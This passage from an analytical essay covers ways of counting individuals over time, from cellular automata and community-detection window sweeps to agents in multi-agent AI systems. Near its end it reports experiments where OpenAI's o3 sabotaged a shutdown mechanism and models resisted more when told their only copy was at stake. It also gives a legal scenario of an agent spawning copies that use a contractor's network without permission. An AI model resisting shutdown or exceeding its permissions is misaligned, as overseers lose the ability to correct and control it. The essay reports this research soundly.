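Disturbances can't pass between the squares once they have moved apart, because an effect spreads by at most one cell per step and the squares move away from one another at least that fast. By time q, the parent has therefore become four separated individuals.

This result holds for a wide range of thresholds. With a parent of side 4, disturbing one square leaves 0 bits unknown in that square's later positions and all 16 bits unknown in the other three. The split into four therefore holds at any threshold from 0 to just under 16 bits, or just under q² bits for a parent of side q. Doubrovinski calls the extent of this range the split's persistence and treats it as a degree of individuality. A split that appeared only between 3 and 5 bits would be marginal.

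But persistence depends heavily on size. A square of side 10 scores about 100 and one of side 4 about 16, although the rule copies both in the same way. Dividing by the number of cells would remove most of this difference. In the version based on description length, the range is also shortened by a constant at each end, and nobody has calculated these constants. If each were 100 bits, the range would be empty for any square of side 14 or less, but would run from 100 to 9,900 bits for a square of side 100.

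The count of four covers only the four lineages that Doubrovinski chose to follow. To check for others, he considers every connected region that reveals the parent's disturbances and is nearly as small as such a region can be. The region has to be connected because half of the eastern square and half of the western one together also determine the parent. He proves that at large powers of two all such regions lie at the four squares, and that each lineage of these regions follows only one square. He conjectures that the full count is four at all times from q onwards.

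### How sampling times change the result

For a parent of side 4, Doubrovinski counted the square regions of the same size that determine the parent, at twelve different times. There were sixteen at times 12 and 20 and four at all the others, although at time 1 the four overlapped in a single cluster. Time 12 is 8 + 4, so the rule first makes four copies and then four copies of each. The twelve inner copies cancel out by time 16 and leave no lasting descendants.

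The number of copies keeps changing. Doubrovinski (2026), in *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata*, proves that the parity rule makes 4^J exact copies of any pattern when the time is a sum of J suitably spaced powers of two. A parent of side 4 has four copies at time 64, sixteen at time 72 (64 + 8), sixty-four at time 584 (512 + 64 + 8) and four again at time 1,024. An analyst who checked only at powers of two would therefore always count four copies.

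Sampling times also affect whether a descendant looks independent of the parent's surroundings. Doubrovinski calls a region autonomous if disturbances to the region reach a later region in full while disturbances to the ring of cells around it do not. This criterion is an experimental counterpart of a Markov blanket. He disturbed rings one and two cells wide around a parent of side 4 and measured how many bits reached the eastern square.

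| Time | From a one-cell ring | From a two-cell ring |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 bits | 8 bits |
| 5 | 12 bits | 16 bits |
| 6 | 8 bits | 16 bits |
| 8 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 10 | 10 bits | 16 bits |
| 12 | 2 bits | 8 bits |
| 15 | 12 bits | 12 bits |
| 16, 24 and 32 | 0 bits | 0 bits |

(These figures match square rings that include the corners. Doubrovinski's definition of distance excludes the corners of the one-cell ring, which would then also leak nothing at times 4 and 12.)

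A square of side 4 holds only 16 bits, so at times 5, 6 and 10 the wider ring can give the descendant any content. The parent still determines the descendant completely if the ring stays fixed. Both can be true for the same reason as in the earlier coin example, where the next state recorded whether the system and its environment differed.

After any multiple of 8 steps, the rule moves the pattern only by multiples of 8 cells, which is too far for any part of the ring to land inside the square. An analyst who samples every eight steps therefore never sees a leak, however long the record is. One who samples every five steps finds leaks of 16, 16 and 12 bits from the wider ring at times 5, 10 and 15. Both sets of measurements are correct, but only the second analyst would notice that the surroundings affect the descendant.

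### The ship of Theseus and rival approaches

Doubrovinski argues that the original ship of Theseus splits into both later ships, the repaired one and the one reassembled from the old planks, whereas matching methods have to identify one of them with the original. Before the keepers remove the planks, he argues, a disturbance to any part of the ship reaches the repaired ship through the hull and the reassembled ship through the planks. Afterwards, the two ships no longer affect each other. The time of the split is well defined for each threshold, and he thinks the question of which ship is the original has no further answer.

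This illustration is informal, and his definitions don't seem to support it in every case. Suppose each plank has carved marks worth 4 bits, and the keepers replace the planks with plain timber. The marks then survive only in the reassembled ship. With a threshold of 20 bits, the hull stops being a lineage at the sixth replacement, when it has lost 24 bits, so only the reassembled ship descends from the original. If the keepers copy the marks onto each new plank, both ships carry them and the ship does split.

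Doubrovinski compares his framework with other approaches on seven conditions. The table gives his verdicts on four of them.

| Condition | Doubrovinski | Krakauer and colleagues | Ay and Polani | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishes exact copies | yes | undetermined | yes | yes |
| Allows complete turnover | yes | no | not applicable | no |
| Represents splits and mergers | yes | no | not applicable | no |
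| Works on a single run | yes | no | partly | partly |

He calls the verdicts on the other approaches provisional and says the table isn't a ranking. It wouldn't work well as one, because he designed his own framework to meet these conditions. At least one verdict, the "no" for Krakauer and colleagues on turnover, is debatable because their measures allow a different set of variables at each step. The "yes" for his own framework on turnover also needs qualifying, since the ship with plain new planks fails his test.

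### What the framework can't yet do

So far, the framework has not picked out a natural individual in any worked example. Under the parity rule, the leaks are the same for every square of a given size, including an empty one, so autonomy gives no reason to prefer one region to another. Doubrovinski suggests a better test would be an automaton whose patterns have self-repairing membranes, but leaves building one as an open problem.

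Self-repair may also conflict with the definition of a lineage. If a flame returns to its usual shape after a gust of wind, its later state no longer shows what the gust did. At a low threshold, the flame fails to pass on its own disturbances, even though it's a central example of a transient individual. A higher threshold would tolerate the lost information but could hide small differences between individuals.

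The genealogy doesn't show whether an individual made its own copies, either. The parity rule copies any pattern, so the copying is due to the rule and not the pattern. In his work on self-reproduction, Doubrovinski describes two abstract systems whose objects consist of a machine and a tape describing it. The first system builds the offspring's machine from the tape, while the second copies the parent's machine. As long as the machine matches the tape, the records of the two systems are identical. If someone alters the parent's machine but not the tape, the offspring have the original machine in the first system and the altered one in the second.

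Other limits are practical. The framework assumes a deterministic system, so any difference between two runs must come from the disturbance. No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every input, and a file compressor gives only an upper bound. Counting avoids this problem for disturbances, but not for measuring changes in content or the information needed to locate a region. Counting every possible disturbance is also infeasible for large regions, since one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible contents.

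An analyst can test a random sample of disturbances instead. If three quarters or fewer of all the disturbances would pass, the chance of eleven passing in a row would be at most about 4%, so eleven successes are fairly good evidence that the share is higher. But most random changes to a program's memory would crash it, which would reveal little about how the program normally behaves. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) objects more broadly that it's unclear how far intervention-based measures describe a system when nobody disturbs it. And for a historical record of people, animals or accounts, the experiment is usually impossible.

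### Replaying software with one message changed

Software is a more promising case, because an analyst can restart a system, return it to an earlier point and change one message. This requires a record of everything that could vary between runs, including model outputs, tool results and the order of events. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents SymTrace, a system that uses such a record to study failures in groups of AI agents. SymTrace restarts the agents and gives them the recorded results as long as their requests match the record, then lets them run live from a chosen point.

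Luan and colleagues used SymTrace on 536 failed runs. Every replayed step matched the record, but the same failure reappeared in only 80.78% of replays, compared with 67.97% of complete reruns. In one case, three replays with identical beginnings produced three different answers. In another, a request to Wikipedia succeeded in the original run but was refused in the replay. The agents' surroundings therefore have to be reset or isolated as well, and even then the live part of the replay can vary.

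A single altered replay is therefore weak evidence. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, explains that a hosted language model's output can vary even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness, because rounding errors depend on how the provider groups requests. His method also reruns each step many times unchanged, so that the analyst can check whether the altered runs differ from the original more than the unaltered ones do. For the 55 messages in the example log, 20 altered and 20 unaltered replays per message would take 2,200 runs. Shah used simulated tools, and his method doesn't cover real ones with side effects, such as payments or sent e-mails.

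The analyst needs to compare the contents of messages as well as who called whom. In *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems*, Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra (2026) altered tables, text and other extracted data in 614 pairs of agent runs. In 40.3% of the runs, the agents took a different course but still reached the correct answer. In 15.3%, the sequence of actions stayed similar but the answer was wrong. Comparing only who called whom would miss much of the disturbance in those runs. The number of alternatives tested also limits how much influence the analyst can detect. A test with 16 versions of a message can detect at most 4 bits.

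Which agents run live also matters. The tool Chronicle (Chawla and Koul, 2026) can supply some results from the record while other parts of the system run with new code. This helps test direct influence, but a disturbance cannot pass through an agent whose outputs come from the record. To find out whether two agents belong to the same individual, the analyst has to let every agent that might connect them respond to the change.

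In the example log, an analyst could alter D's message to E at minute 7. If E through H then vary no more than normal, that message gives little reason to treat all eight units as one individual. But the log may be too short for a full test. If a change can cross only one contact per minute, it can reach E at minute 7, F at minute 8 and G at minute 12, but the record ends before it could reach H.

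## Checking a count by varying the window

Most records come from systems that nobody can replay, so an analyst has to check the count another way. Repeating the count with different windows can show that a result holds for only one choice of window, but it can't prove that the count is right.

### Running a window sweep

The grouping method, the matching rule and the test for individuality stay the same throughout, and only the windows change:

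1. Choose window lengths that grow by a roughly constant factor, from the resolution of the record up to a length that still leaves several windows.
2. For each length, try several starting points and at least two strides.
3. Find, match and test the groups each time, and plot the count against window length.
4. Look for ranges of length over which the count and the members both stay nearly the same.
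5. Repeat the sweep on shuffled records.

The window lengths grow by a constant factor because an extra minute changes a one-minute window far more than a one-hour window. For the same reason, it makes sense to measure a range where the count stays steady by the ratio of its longest window to its shortest. Lags and permitted gaps should stay fixed in minutes so that the sweep changes only the window length.

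The table shows how the counts for the example log change as the window varies. Groups are connected components, and the windows are side by side. The last column counts each set of members once, however often it appears.

| Window | Mean groups per window | Same, with times shuffled | Distinct groups in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3.4 | 3.4 | 7 |
| 2 minutes | 2.8 | 2.9 | 7 |
| 3 minutes | 2.3 | 2.5 | 6 |
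| 4 minutes | 1.7 | 2.2 | 3 |
| 6 minutes | 1.5 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 12 minutes | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The mean does not level off as the window length changes. The number of distinct groups is three with both four-minute and six-minute windows, but the longer window is only 1.5 times the shorter, and the match depends on where the windows start. If six-minute windows start at minute 2, the only complete one covers minutes 2–7 and joins all eight units into one group.

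The number of groups can also stay the same while their members change. With three-minute windows, minutes 4–6 and 7–9 each contain two groups. The groups are A–D and E–H in the first window, and A–B and C–H in the second.

To shuffle the times, the analyst gives each contact between B and C, F and G, or D and E a random minute, without changing how many contacts each pair has. The real log differs most from the shuffled ones with a four-minute window, which matches the interval at which B–C and F–G repeat. But about 8% of shuffled logs have an equally low mean, so a 12-minute record is too short to establish the rhythm. With a 12-minute window, shuffling makes no difference because the window contains the whole record. Shuffling times tests only the timing, so to test whether the groups are denser than chance, an analyst can exchange partners among simultaneous contacts, which preserves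 how active each unit is.

### Why a count can hold steady

A count can stay the same over a wide range of windows if ties within groups act much faster than ties between them. Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, called such systems nearly decomposable. The groups behave almost independently in the short run, and one variable per group is enough to describe the system in the long run.

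A common illustration is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. After a few hours, all the cubicles in a room have the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the building is the same temperature throughout. Someone who grouped cubicles by temperature would at first find many groups, then one per room for a long time, and finally one for the whole building.

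Contacts can separate in the same way. Suppose K and L have contact once a minute on average, as do M and N, while L and M have contact only once every 1,000 minutes. If the waits are exponential, the expected number of components in a window of η minutes is

1 + 2e^(−η) + e^(−η/1000),

because the four units start as four components and each active link removes one. The last column of the table replaces the 1,000 minutes with 10.

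| Window | Slow tie every 1,000 minutes | Same, without single units | Slow tie every 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 2.73 | 1.26 | 2.64 |
| 3 minutes | 2.10 | 1.90 | 1.84 |
| 10 minutes | 1.99 | 1.99 | 1.37 |
| 30 minutes | 1.97 | 1.97 | 1.05 |
| 100 minutes | 1.90 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 minutes | 1.37 | 1.37 | 1.00 |

The count stays within about 0.1 of two for windows from 3 to 100 minutes with the very slow tie. With the faster one, it falls to two at a window of about 2.3 minutes and keeps falling. The example log resembles the second case because its fast and slow ties are too similar in pace for the number of components to settle.

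Yu, Delvenne and colleagues (2020), in *Severability of mesoscale components and local time scales in dynamical networks*, point out how demanding the original condition is. Leaving any group has to take longer than spreading through even the slowest group. They see little reason for large, varied networks to be so uniform, so they assess each group separately. They follow a random walker and define a group's severability over a time t as

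σ = (ρ + μ)/2.

Here ρ is the probability that the walker hasn't left the group by time t, and μ measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how independent the walker's position within the group has become of its starting point. The time t must be long enough for the walker to spread through the group, but if t is too long, the walker has probably left.

The test network has 256 nodes in groups of 64, each made up of groups of 16. A node has about 16 links on average, of which about 13 stay in its group of 16 and fewer than one leaves its group of 64. As the window t increases, the best group around a node jumps from the node alone to 16 members, then 64, then the whole network. On a regular grid, the best group grows gradually and no size stands out.

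Yu and colleagues also tested whether a single variable could represent a whole group. They simulated a power network made of three linked copies of a standard 24-node grid. When they replaced one copy with a single variable, the rest of the network behaved almost as before. Replacing an arbitrary but comparable part of the network caused large errors. This is stronger evidence than a steady count because it tests how the group affects the rest of the network.

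Varying the walker's time changes how far the walker travels on a fixed network, while varying the window length changes the network itself, but both sweeps can mislead in similar ways. In *Stability of graph communities across time scales*, Delvenne, Yaliraki and Barahona (2008) studied 379 researchers linked by joint work. The division with the highest modularity had 21 groups, but it was best only for a short range of times, while a division into five lasted much longer. A division into two also lasted, which is less impressive because the best division for very long walks nearly always has one or two groups. The long stretch of a window sweep in which everything belongs to one component deserves the same suspicion.

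Groups found at a coarse scale needn't be combinations of the finer ones. In a small network in *Geometric Multiscale Community Detection* (2017), three groups become two because the middle group breaks up. The analyst should repeat any random grouping method at each setting. *Markov dynamics as a zooming lens for multiscale community detection* (2011) plots the disagreement between repeated runs next to the number of groups, and in one test network the disagreement is lowest where the number of groups stays constant.

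More than one count can be steady. In the 12-minute snapshot of the example log, the four busy pairs had the highest modularity over a 15-fold range of the resolution parameter, and two groups of four had the highest over an 11-fold range. Neither range gives a reason to discard the other count.

### Influence campaigns from ten seconds to a day

Panayiotou et al. tried seven window lengths and three strides on their 14 labelled campaigns. They weighted each link by the number of posts that both accounts reposted in the window, and dropped accounts without links. They then ran the Louvain algorithm on each pair of consecutive windows. The table gives the mean number of groups for three campaigns, using side-by-side windows.

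| Window | Qatar | Egypt and UAE | Catalonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 1 minute | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 15 minutes | 13.2 | 3.0 | 6.8 |
| 1 hour | 38.7 | 3.8 | 18.1 |
| 6 hours | 167.1 | 5.6 | 68.6 |
| 12 hours | 286.2 | 7.0 | 106.3 |
| 1 day | 525.7 | 14.0 | 101.0 |

The Qatar count doesn't hold steady over any range of window lengths. The Egypt and UAE count is much less sensitive to window length, rising from 2.3 to 7.0 as the window grows 720-fold, from one minute to 12 hours. It then doubles at one day, but that figure may rest on very little data. Nine of the 12 campaigns with a one-day result have whole-number averages, which suggests that many of these averages come from a single pair of windows.

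These counts rise with window length, while the number of components in the example log falls. The difference comes from whether a longer window adds active units. All eight units in the log exchange messages every minute, so a longer window can only join existing groups. In the campaigns, most accounts share no repost with anyone in a given ten seconds. Panayiotou et al. drop these accounts from that window, and longer windows bring them back.

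Multiplying the mean number of groups by their mean size roughly estimates how many accounts return. In the Qatar data, the groups cover about 0.03% of the campaign's accounts with ten-second windows and roughly 30% with one-day windows. In the Egypt and UAE data, the share rises from about 2% to about 28%. In most campaigns the average group stays a similar size relative to the campaign, so longer windows mainly add groups instead of merging them.

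Both effects appear in the earlier example of K, L, M and N if the analyst leaves out single units. As the window lengthens, the count first rises towards two as the pairs become visible, then falls towards one as the slow tie joins them. Within the steady range, counting single units as groups makes almost no difference. The campaigns might show a similar fall at windows longer than a day. Catalonia's slight drop after 12 hours could be the start of one or a result of the small number of windows.

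Precision (the share of a group's members who were campaign accounts) generally fell as windows got longer, so having more groups didn't mean finding the campaigns more accurately. The high precision of short windows should also be interpreted with care, because Panayiotou et al. calculated it only for windows with at least one group in which campaign accounts were the majority. In the Egypt and UAE and the Ghana and Nigeria campaigns, more than 80% of windows had such a group even at short lengths. In the Armenia campaign and one of the two Venezuela campaigns, almost none did.

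Changing the window also changed how many posts linked accounts in the same group shared, which a plot of the count alone would not show. In the Egypt and UAE data, they shared about 2 posts on average with ten-second windows, 31 with 12-hour windows and 1.5 with one-day windows.

Overlap mattered little here, but a sweep should still vary the stride because it had a large effect on the number of group events in the Polish website data.

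### Groups visible in five minutes

Short windows hid many of the repost groups but made the students' gatherings easy to see. Lehmann (2019), in *Fundamental structures in dynamic communication networks*, explains this by the type of communication. People who meet face to face are all present at once, so a short window contains the whole group. Text messages and posts are asynchronous: people send and read them at different times, so a short window is almost empty. Phone calls are synchronous but join only two people. One minute of the students' calls at the busiest time consisted entirely of separate pairs, while five minutes of proximity data from the same project showed larger groups. Lehmann therefore advises against general comparisons between networks of different types.

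Shorter time slices have fewer links, which could make any network look more divided. Sekara and colleagues checked this by drawing random samples of links from the daily network, equal in size to the short slices. The samples looked very different from the real slices, so the clear groups did not come just from fewer links.

They also built a simple model in which people wander at random and make contact when they are close. With reasonable settings, it produced gatherings of roughly realistic size and duration. But the model's gatherings never recurred, whereas many real sets of people met again over weeks and months. Size and duration alone are therefore poor evidence that a group is more than a chance meeting.

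Sekara and colleagues call a set of people who meet repeatedly a core. Most cores appeared only a few times, while the most active could appear several times a day. Counting only cores that met more than once a month, students typically belonged to one or two that met mainly off campus and an average of 2.7 that met mainly on campus. The researchers found these cores by matching groups from short windows over a long period, and wouldn't have found them by using a longer window.

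Phone records, which are separate from the proximity data, also supported the result. Members made more calls and sent more messages than usual before they met, especially at weekends. This evidence doesn't depend on how the researchers divided the proximity data.

### Groups too weak or brief to find

A low count can also mean that a window contains too few contacts to reveal the groups. Ghasemian, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Detectability thresholds and optimal algorithms for community structure in dynamic networks*, calculated the limit for a simple model. At each step, a unit keeps its group with probability r and otherwise picks one at random, possibly the same one. The model then draws new links for every snapshot. Groups are detectable if

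cλ² > (1 − r²)/(1 + r²),

where c is the average number of links per unit in a snapshot and λ measures how strongly links favour the unit's own group. With two equal groups, λ is the share of links inside the group minus the share outside.

Suppose units have four links per snapshot and 70% of those links stay inside the group. Then λ is 0.4 and cλ² is 0.64. If units choose a new group at every step (r = 0), the right-hand side is 1, so the groups are undetectable. If r is above about 0.47, combining snapshots makes the groups detectable. If nobody ever changes group (r = 1), a long enough record can reveal even very weak groups.

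The formula also shows what shorter snapshots can achieve. Let each unit have κ contacts per minute and spend d minutes on average before picking again. A snapshot of w minutes then has c = κw and r = e^(−w/d). When w is much shorter than d, the right-hand side is close to w/d, so w cancels out and the condition becomes

κdλ² > 1.

With λ at 0.4, a unit needs more than 6.25 contacts per stay, however finely the analyst divides the record. An analyst who treats each snapshot separately has fewer window lengths to choose from, because each window must contain more than 6.25 contacts per unit and still be short compared with a stay. At one contact per minute and stays of 100 minutes, usable windows are longer than 6.25 minutes but well below 100. If stays last only five minutes, no window is usable, because it would have to be longer than a stay.

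In simulations with 512 units and 40 snapshots, two algorithms found the groups almost down to the predicted limit, though Ghasemian and colleagues gave them the model's correct settings. For two groups in a single static network, mathematicians have proved that no method can do better than chance below the limit. Ghasemian and colleagues conjecture that the same holds for changing groups. With more than four groups, detection may be possible below the limit, but probably only with impractically long calculations.

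Real links often last from one snapshot to the next, and this persistence can provide extra evidence of groups. *Random graph models for dynamic networks* (2016) shows that differences in how fast links appear and disappear can reveal groups even when links are equally common inside and outside them. Detecting these differences requires a long record, and an analyst who pools the whole record into one window can no longer see them.

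Pooling also makes short-lived groups harder to find. Taylor, Caceres and Mucha (2016), in *Super-resolution community detection for layer-aggregated multilayer networks*, hid a small group in M of L snapshots and added the snapshots together. With N units, the smallest group that their method can detect has about

K* = (√(NL)/M) × √(p(1 − p))/(q − p)

members, where p is the usual chance of a link and q the chance inside the group. The table uses 10,000 units, a usual link chance of 1% and a group whose members all have links to one another.

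| Snapshots pooled | Snapshots that contain the group | Smallest detectable group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 10 members |
| 2 | 2 | about 7 members |
| 16 | 2 | about 20 members |
| 16 | 16 | about 3 members |
| 100 | 2 | about 50 members |

Pooling L snapshots helps only if the group is present in more than √L of them, such as more than 4 of 16 or more than 10 of 100. A transient group can therefore disappear from a sweep long before another group absorbs it, because the added snapshots contain only noise.

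Pooling snapshots is much safer if groups last throughout the window. Taylor, Shai and colleagues (2015) found in *Enhanced detectability of community structure in multilayer networks through layer aggregation* that the smallest detectable difference between the chances of a link within and between two groups then shrinks in proportion to 1/√L, where L is the number of snapshots pooled. In one example, the chances differed by 0.10, which was too small to detect in a single snapshot because the limit was 0.11. Adding a second snapshot would lower the limit to about 0.08, making the groups detectable.

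If the analyst records only whether a link exists, the result depends heavily on the link rule. Requiring a link in every snapshot works better when links are common, and requiring it in at least one works better when they are rare. The 2016 paper found that requiring a link in a suitable minimum number of snapshots can reveal groups far below the detection limit for simply adding the snapshots, but different minimums reveal different groups. So an analyst looking for transient groups should vary the link rule as well as the window.

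### Testing with planted mergers and splits

Simulated records can show whether a sweep finds the right number of groups, because the analyst knows what the simulation contains. *Benchmark model to assess community structure in evolving networks* (Granell, Darst and colleagues, 2015) describes three kinds of simulated history. In the first, two groups grow and shrink by exchanging members. In the second, two groups merge and split. The third combines both processes.

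In the merger test, each group has 32 members and half of all possible links inside it. The share of possible links between the groups rises from 5% to 50% over 50 steps, then falls again. The groups become indistinguishable before the two shares are equal, at about 34% (step 32) according to the approximate detection limit that Granell and colleagues use. The planted merger therefore lasts from about step 32 to step 68. A method that still reports two groups at step 40 is wrong by this standard, although links are still denser inside the original groups.

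Granell and colleagues tried multislice modularity on these histories. Without coupling between snapshots, it was mostly correct but made mistakes when the groups differed greatly in size, because modularity is biased towards groups of equal size. A coupling of 0.5 gave good results. They also compared the planted and detected groups over several consecutive steps, since a method can do well at each step and still get the history wrong.

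Cazabet and colleagues let users write any history as a list of events, including groups that disappear and return. Besides identity loss, they found two common errors in their tests. In a glitch, a single unit briefly switches group for no reason, which adds false events. In oversimplification, a method merges separate groups to make the history smoother, which lowers the count.

None of the six algorithms was best overall. In random histories with about 100 units and 1,200 steps, grouping each snapshot separately matched the planted history best when the groups were clear, but smoothing helped when they were blurred. A method that works well on clear simulated groups may therefore do badly on a noisy log.

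Both benchmarks start with a network that has a definite set of links at every step, so they don't test how an analyst pools brief contacts. To check a sweep, the analyst can generate timed contacts from a planted history, with rates and gaps similar to those in the real record. If the sweep recovers the planted number at some window lengths, those lengths are good candidates for the real record. If it doesn't recover the number at any length, a steady range in the real record is weak evidence for the count.

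### What to report

Another analyst should be able to repeat the count from its description. The table lists the items the description needs, filled in for the sweep of the example log.

| Item | Example log |
|---|---|
| Units | eight senders of messages, A to H |
| Link rule | at least one message within the window |
| Window | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 minutes, starting at minute 1 |
| Stride | equal to the window length |
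| Grouping method | connected components, including single units |
| Matching rule | groups with the same members are the same group, even after a gap |
| Test for individuality | none, because the log contains no states |
| Range of counts | 7 distinct groups at 1 and 2 minutes, 6 at 3, 3 at 4 and 6, and 1 at 12 |

If the record contains states, the entry for the test should give the analyst's definition of those states, the lag, the threshold and the shuffling method. It should also give the number of samples in each window, because a group can fail the test in short windows just for lack of data. The number of groups and the number that pass the test should have separate entries.

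Changing one item can change the last row completely. With modularity and links weighted by messages, the row would show 7 distinct groups for the one-minute window and 4 for every longer window.

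## Counting agents in multi-agent AI systems

A log of messages between AI agents resembles a log of phone calls, but its units are harder to define. Software can start, copy and stop parts of an AI system within minutes, and an analyst could count any of several kinds of part as a unit. The choice of unit affects the count even before the analyst chooses a time window.

### Units and links

The table lists five candidate units. The durations are rough, and many systems fall outside them.

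| Unit | What it is | Typical duration |
|---|---|---|
| Model | a set of trained weights, which many computers can run at once | months |
| Instance | one running copy of a model with its own instructions | seconds to hours |
| Session | one conversation or task, which may pause and resume | minutes to days |
| Account | a name under which messages appear | minutes to years |
| Process | one running program on a computer | seconds to weeks |

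These units don't fit neatly inside one another. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that a single conversation can move between chips in data centres on different continents, so the hardware doesn't show where one agent ends. Several instances can operate one account, and an operator can replace the model while the account keeps its name and history.

The choice of unit also determines which links exist. If two sessions of the same account exchange messages, the exchange is a link between two units in a log organised by session, but a link from one unit to itself in a log organised by account. Analysts usually discard links from a unit to itself.

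Links have time scales of their own.

| Link | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| Message | a moment |
| Delegation | from the assignment of a task until the result comes back |
| Shared memory | from the writing of a note until another unit reads it |
| Permission | from the grant of a right to act until it expires or someone revokes it |

Shared memory can link units that never run at the same time. Suppose a worker saves a note at minute 5 and stops at minute 10, and another worker reads the note at minute 25. A ten-minute window can include the writing or the reading but not both, so it misses the link. The analyst can avoid this by treating the memory as a unit too, and counting each write or read as a contact with it. But if unrelated teams use the same memory, grouping units by connected components will then put all the teams in one group.

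### Teams assembled during a task

The ten agents in Riedl's guessing games stayed the same throughout, whereas many newer systems change their members as they work. Feng, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents*, describe an agent system at time t as

S^t = (A^t, R^t, E^t, Π^t, x^t),

where A is the team, R the resources it shares, E its environment, Π the rules for coordination and x the state of the whole system. Every part has a time index, so the team can change completely while the system continues.

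In their account, such a system organises its work in three ways. It divides a goal into smaller tasks and records which ones depend on others. It assigns the tasks to agents and determines how they communicate and combine their results. It also tracks progress so that it can isolate failures and recover from them. All three can change the network during a task. A new subtask may add a worker, a dependency may require two workers to exchange results, and the system may replace a worker that fails.

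Arbel and colleagues mention Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that can direct up to 100 subagents on its own, according to its developer. The number of instances in such a system can therefore go from 1 to 101 and back within one task.

The system state x includes task progress, shared results and which agents are available. An analyst could use x to test for individuality because its meaning stays the same when members change. But some parts of x would pass the test too easily. For example, the number of finished tasks can be predicted well from its current value even if the agents never affect one another, so the analyst would need to include a variable that depends on how the agents work together.

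### One coordinator and nine workers

A coordinating process runs for 30 minutes. It starts three new workers every ten minutes, and each runs for ten minutes. Every worker exchanges a message with the coordinator each minute, and the coordinator saves the results in a memory that later workers can read. There are at least four ways to count the agents in this simple system.

| Count | What the analyst counts | Question it answers |
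|---|---|---|
| 10 | all processes that ran | How many programs might have taken a particular action? |
| 4 | processes running at one moment | How much computing capacity did the job need at a time? |
| 3 | teams with mostly different members | How many sets of processes worked together directly? |
| 1 | everything connected through the coordinator and its memory | How many continuing jobs were there? |

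Matching teams by their members gives a count of three. Each team has four members, and consecutive teams share only the coordinator. Two consecutive teams therefore have seven distinct members, so their Jaccard overlap is 1/7, or about 0.14, well below the usual thresholds for a match.

This count depends on where the windows fall. The next table uses connected components in side-by-side windows starting at minute 1 and matches groups in consecutive windows if their overlap is above 0.5.

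| Window length | Windows that include a change of workers | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 5 or 10 minutes | 0 | 3 |
| 4 minutes | 1 | 2 |
| 3 or 6 minutes | 2 | 1 |
| 30 minutes | 1 | 1 |

A window that includes one change of workers has seven members, made up of the coordinator, three old workers and three new ones. It shares four members with the window on either side, an overlap of 4/7, or 0.57. This is enough to match all three windows, so the two teams count as one continuing group. The count depends on whether a window boundary coincides with the change, so it doesn't rise or fall steadily with window length. With a threshold of 0.6, windows of 3 or 6 minutes would give five groups instead of one, because each mixed window would count as a separate group.

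Overlapping windows have a similar effect. Ten-minute windows with a stride of five minutes have 4, 7, 4, 7 and 4 members, and all five match at a threshold of 0.5. Software logs often record when each process starts and stops, so an analyst can avoid mixed windows by placing window boundaries at those times.

The GED method, which weights members by importance, doesn't settle the matter either. The coordinator is a quarter of each team's members and sends or receives every message, so it has half of the team's contact ends. The inclusion of one team in the next is therefore 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, which is too high for a dissolution and too low for a match, so GED assigns no event.

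The group may still count as a single continuing one if its coordinator is replaced. Suppose the coordinator stops at minute 20 and a new one loads its notes. Eleven processes have then run, none of them for the full 30 minutes, and the second and third teams have no member in common and are connected only by the memory. To test whether the memory affects later work, the analyst could change a note from the first ten minutes, replay the rest of the run several times and compare the last three workers' results with those from unaltered replays.

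Testing the continuing group for individuality also requires more than one run, because the workers change only twice in 30 minutes. Two changes are far too few to estimate how much information the group carries from one team to the next.

### Counting by shared goals

Arbel and colleagues want courts to be able to tell which AI caused a harm. In their main example, set in 2030, a user lets an assistant called Claude 6.1-Agent improve a home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a service based on GPT-7, and works with several small Qwen models, an Alexa device and a network-mapping service. The job takes about twenty minutes. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the Claude instance that approved the arrangement.

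The original assistant and its copies could count as one agent or as eighteen, and some of the other systems might belong to the same agent. If a court only needs to find a responsible person, it can rely on "thin" identity, Arbel and colleagues' term for tracing each action to a human. But humans can't supervise everything their agents do, so Arbel and colleagues argue that the law will also need to deter AIs directly. This requires "thick" identity, which means knowing which AIs share a stable set of goals.

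One proposal is to count agents by counting coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. On this view, which follows John Locke's account of persons, mental states belong to one agent if they work together to produce its actions. The agent doesn't have to be conscious, but its behaviour must look like the pursuit of a goal.

They illustrate the idea with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna for Betty's actions won't deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But if both are satisfied whenever either succeeds, one can take the blame while the other continues, so the law has to treat them as one. By the same reasoning, the copies of Claude are one agent if each wants the connection to improve and doesn't care which copy improves it, but separate agents if each wants to be the one that improves it.

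Arbel and colleagues list six obstacles to counting in this way: swarms, cooperation between different models, gradual replacement of parts, rapid creation and deletion, copying, and the difficulty of identifying an AI's goals. They don't offer a procedure for measuring goals or give a count for their own example.

Arbel and colleagues cite one relevant set of experiments, in which Palisade Research tested whether models would resist shutdown. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the instruction referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more often when told that the computer held their only copy. They conclude that at least some models extend their concern for themselves to copies. The results are suggestive, but the changes in wording may have affected the models for other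 reasons, such as how strongly each version seemed to permit a shutdown.

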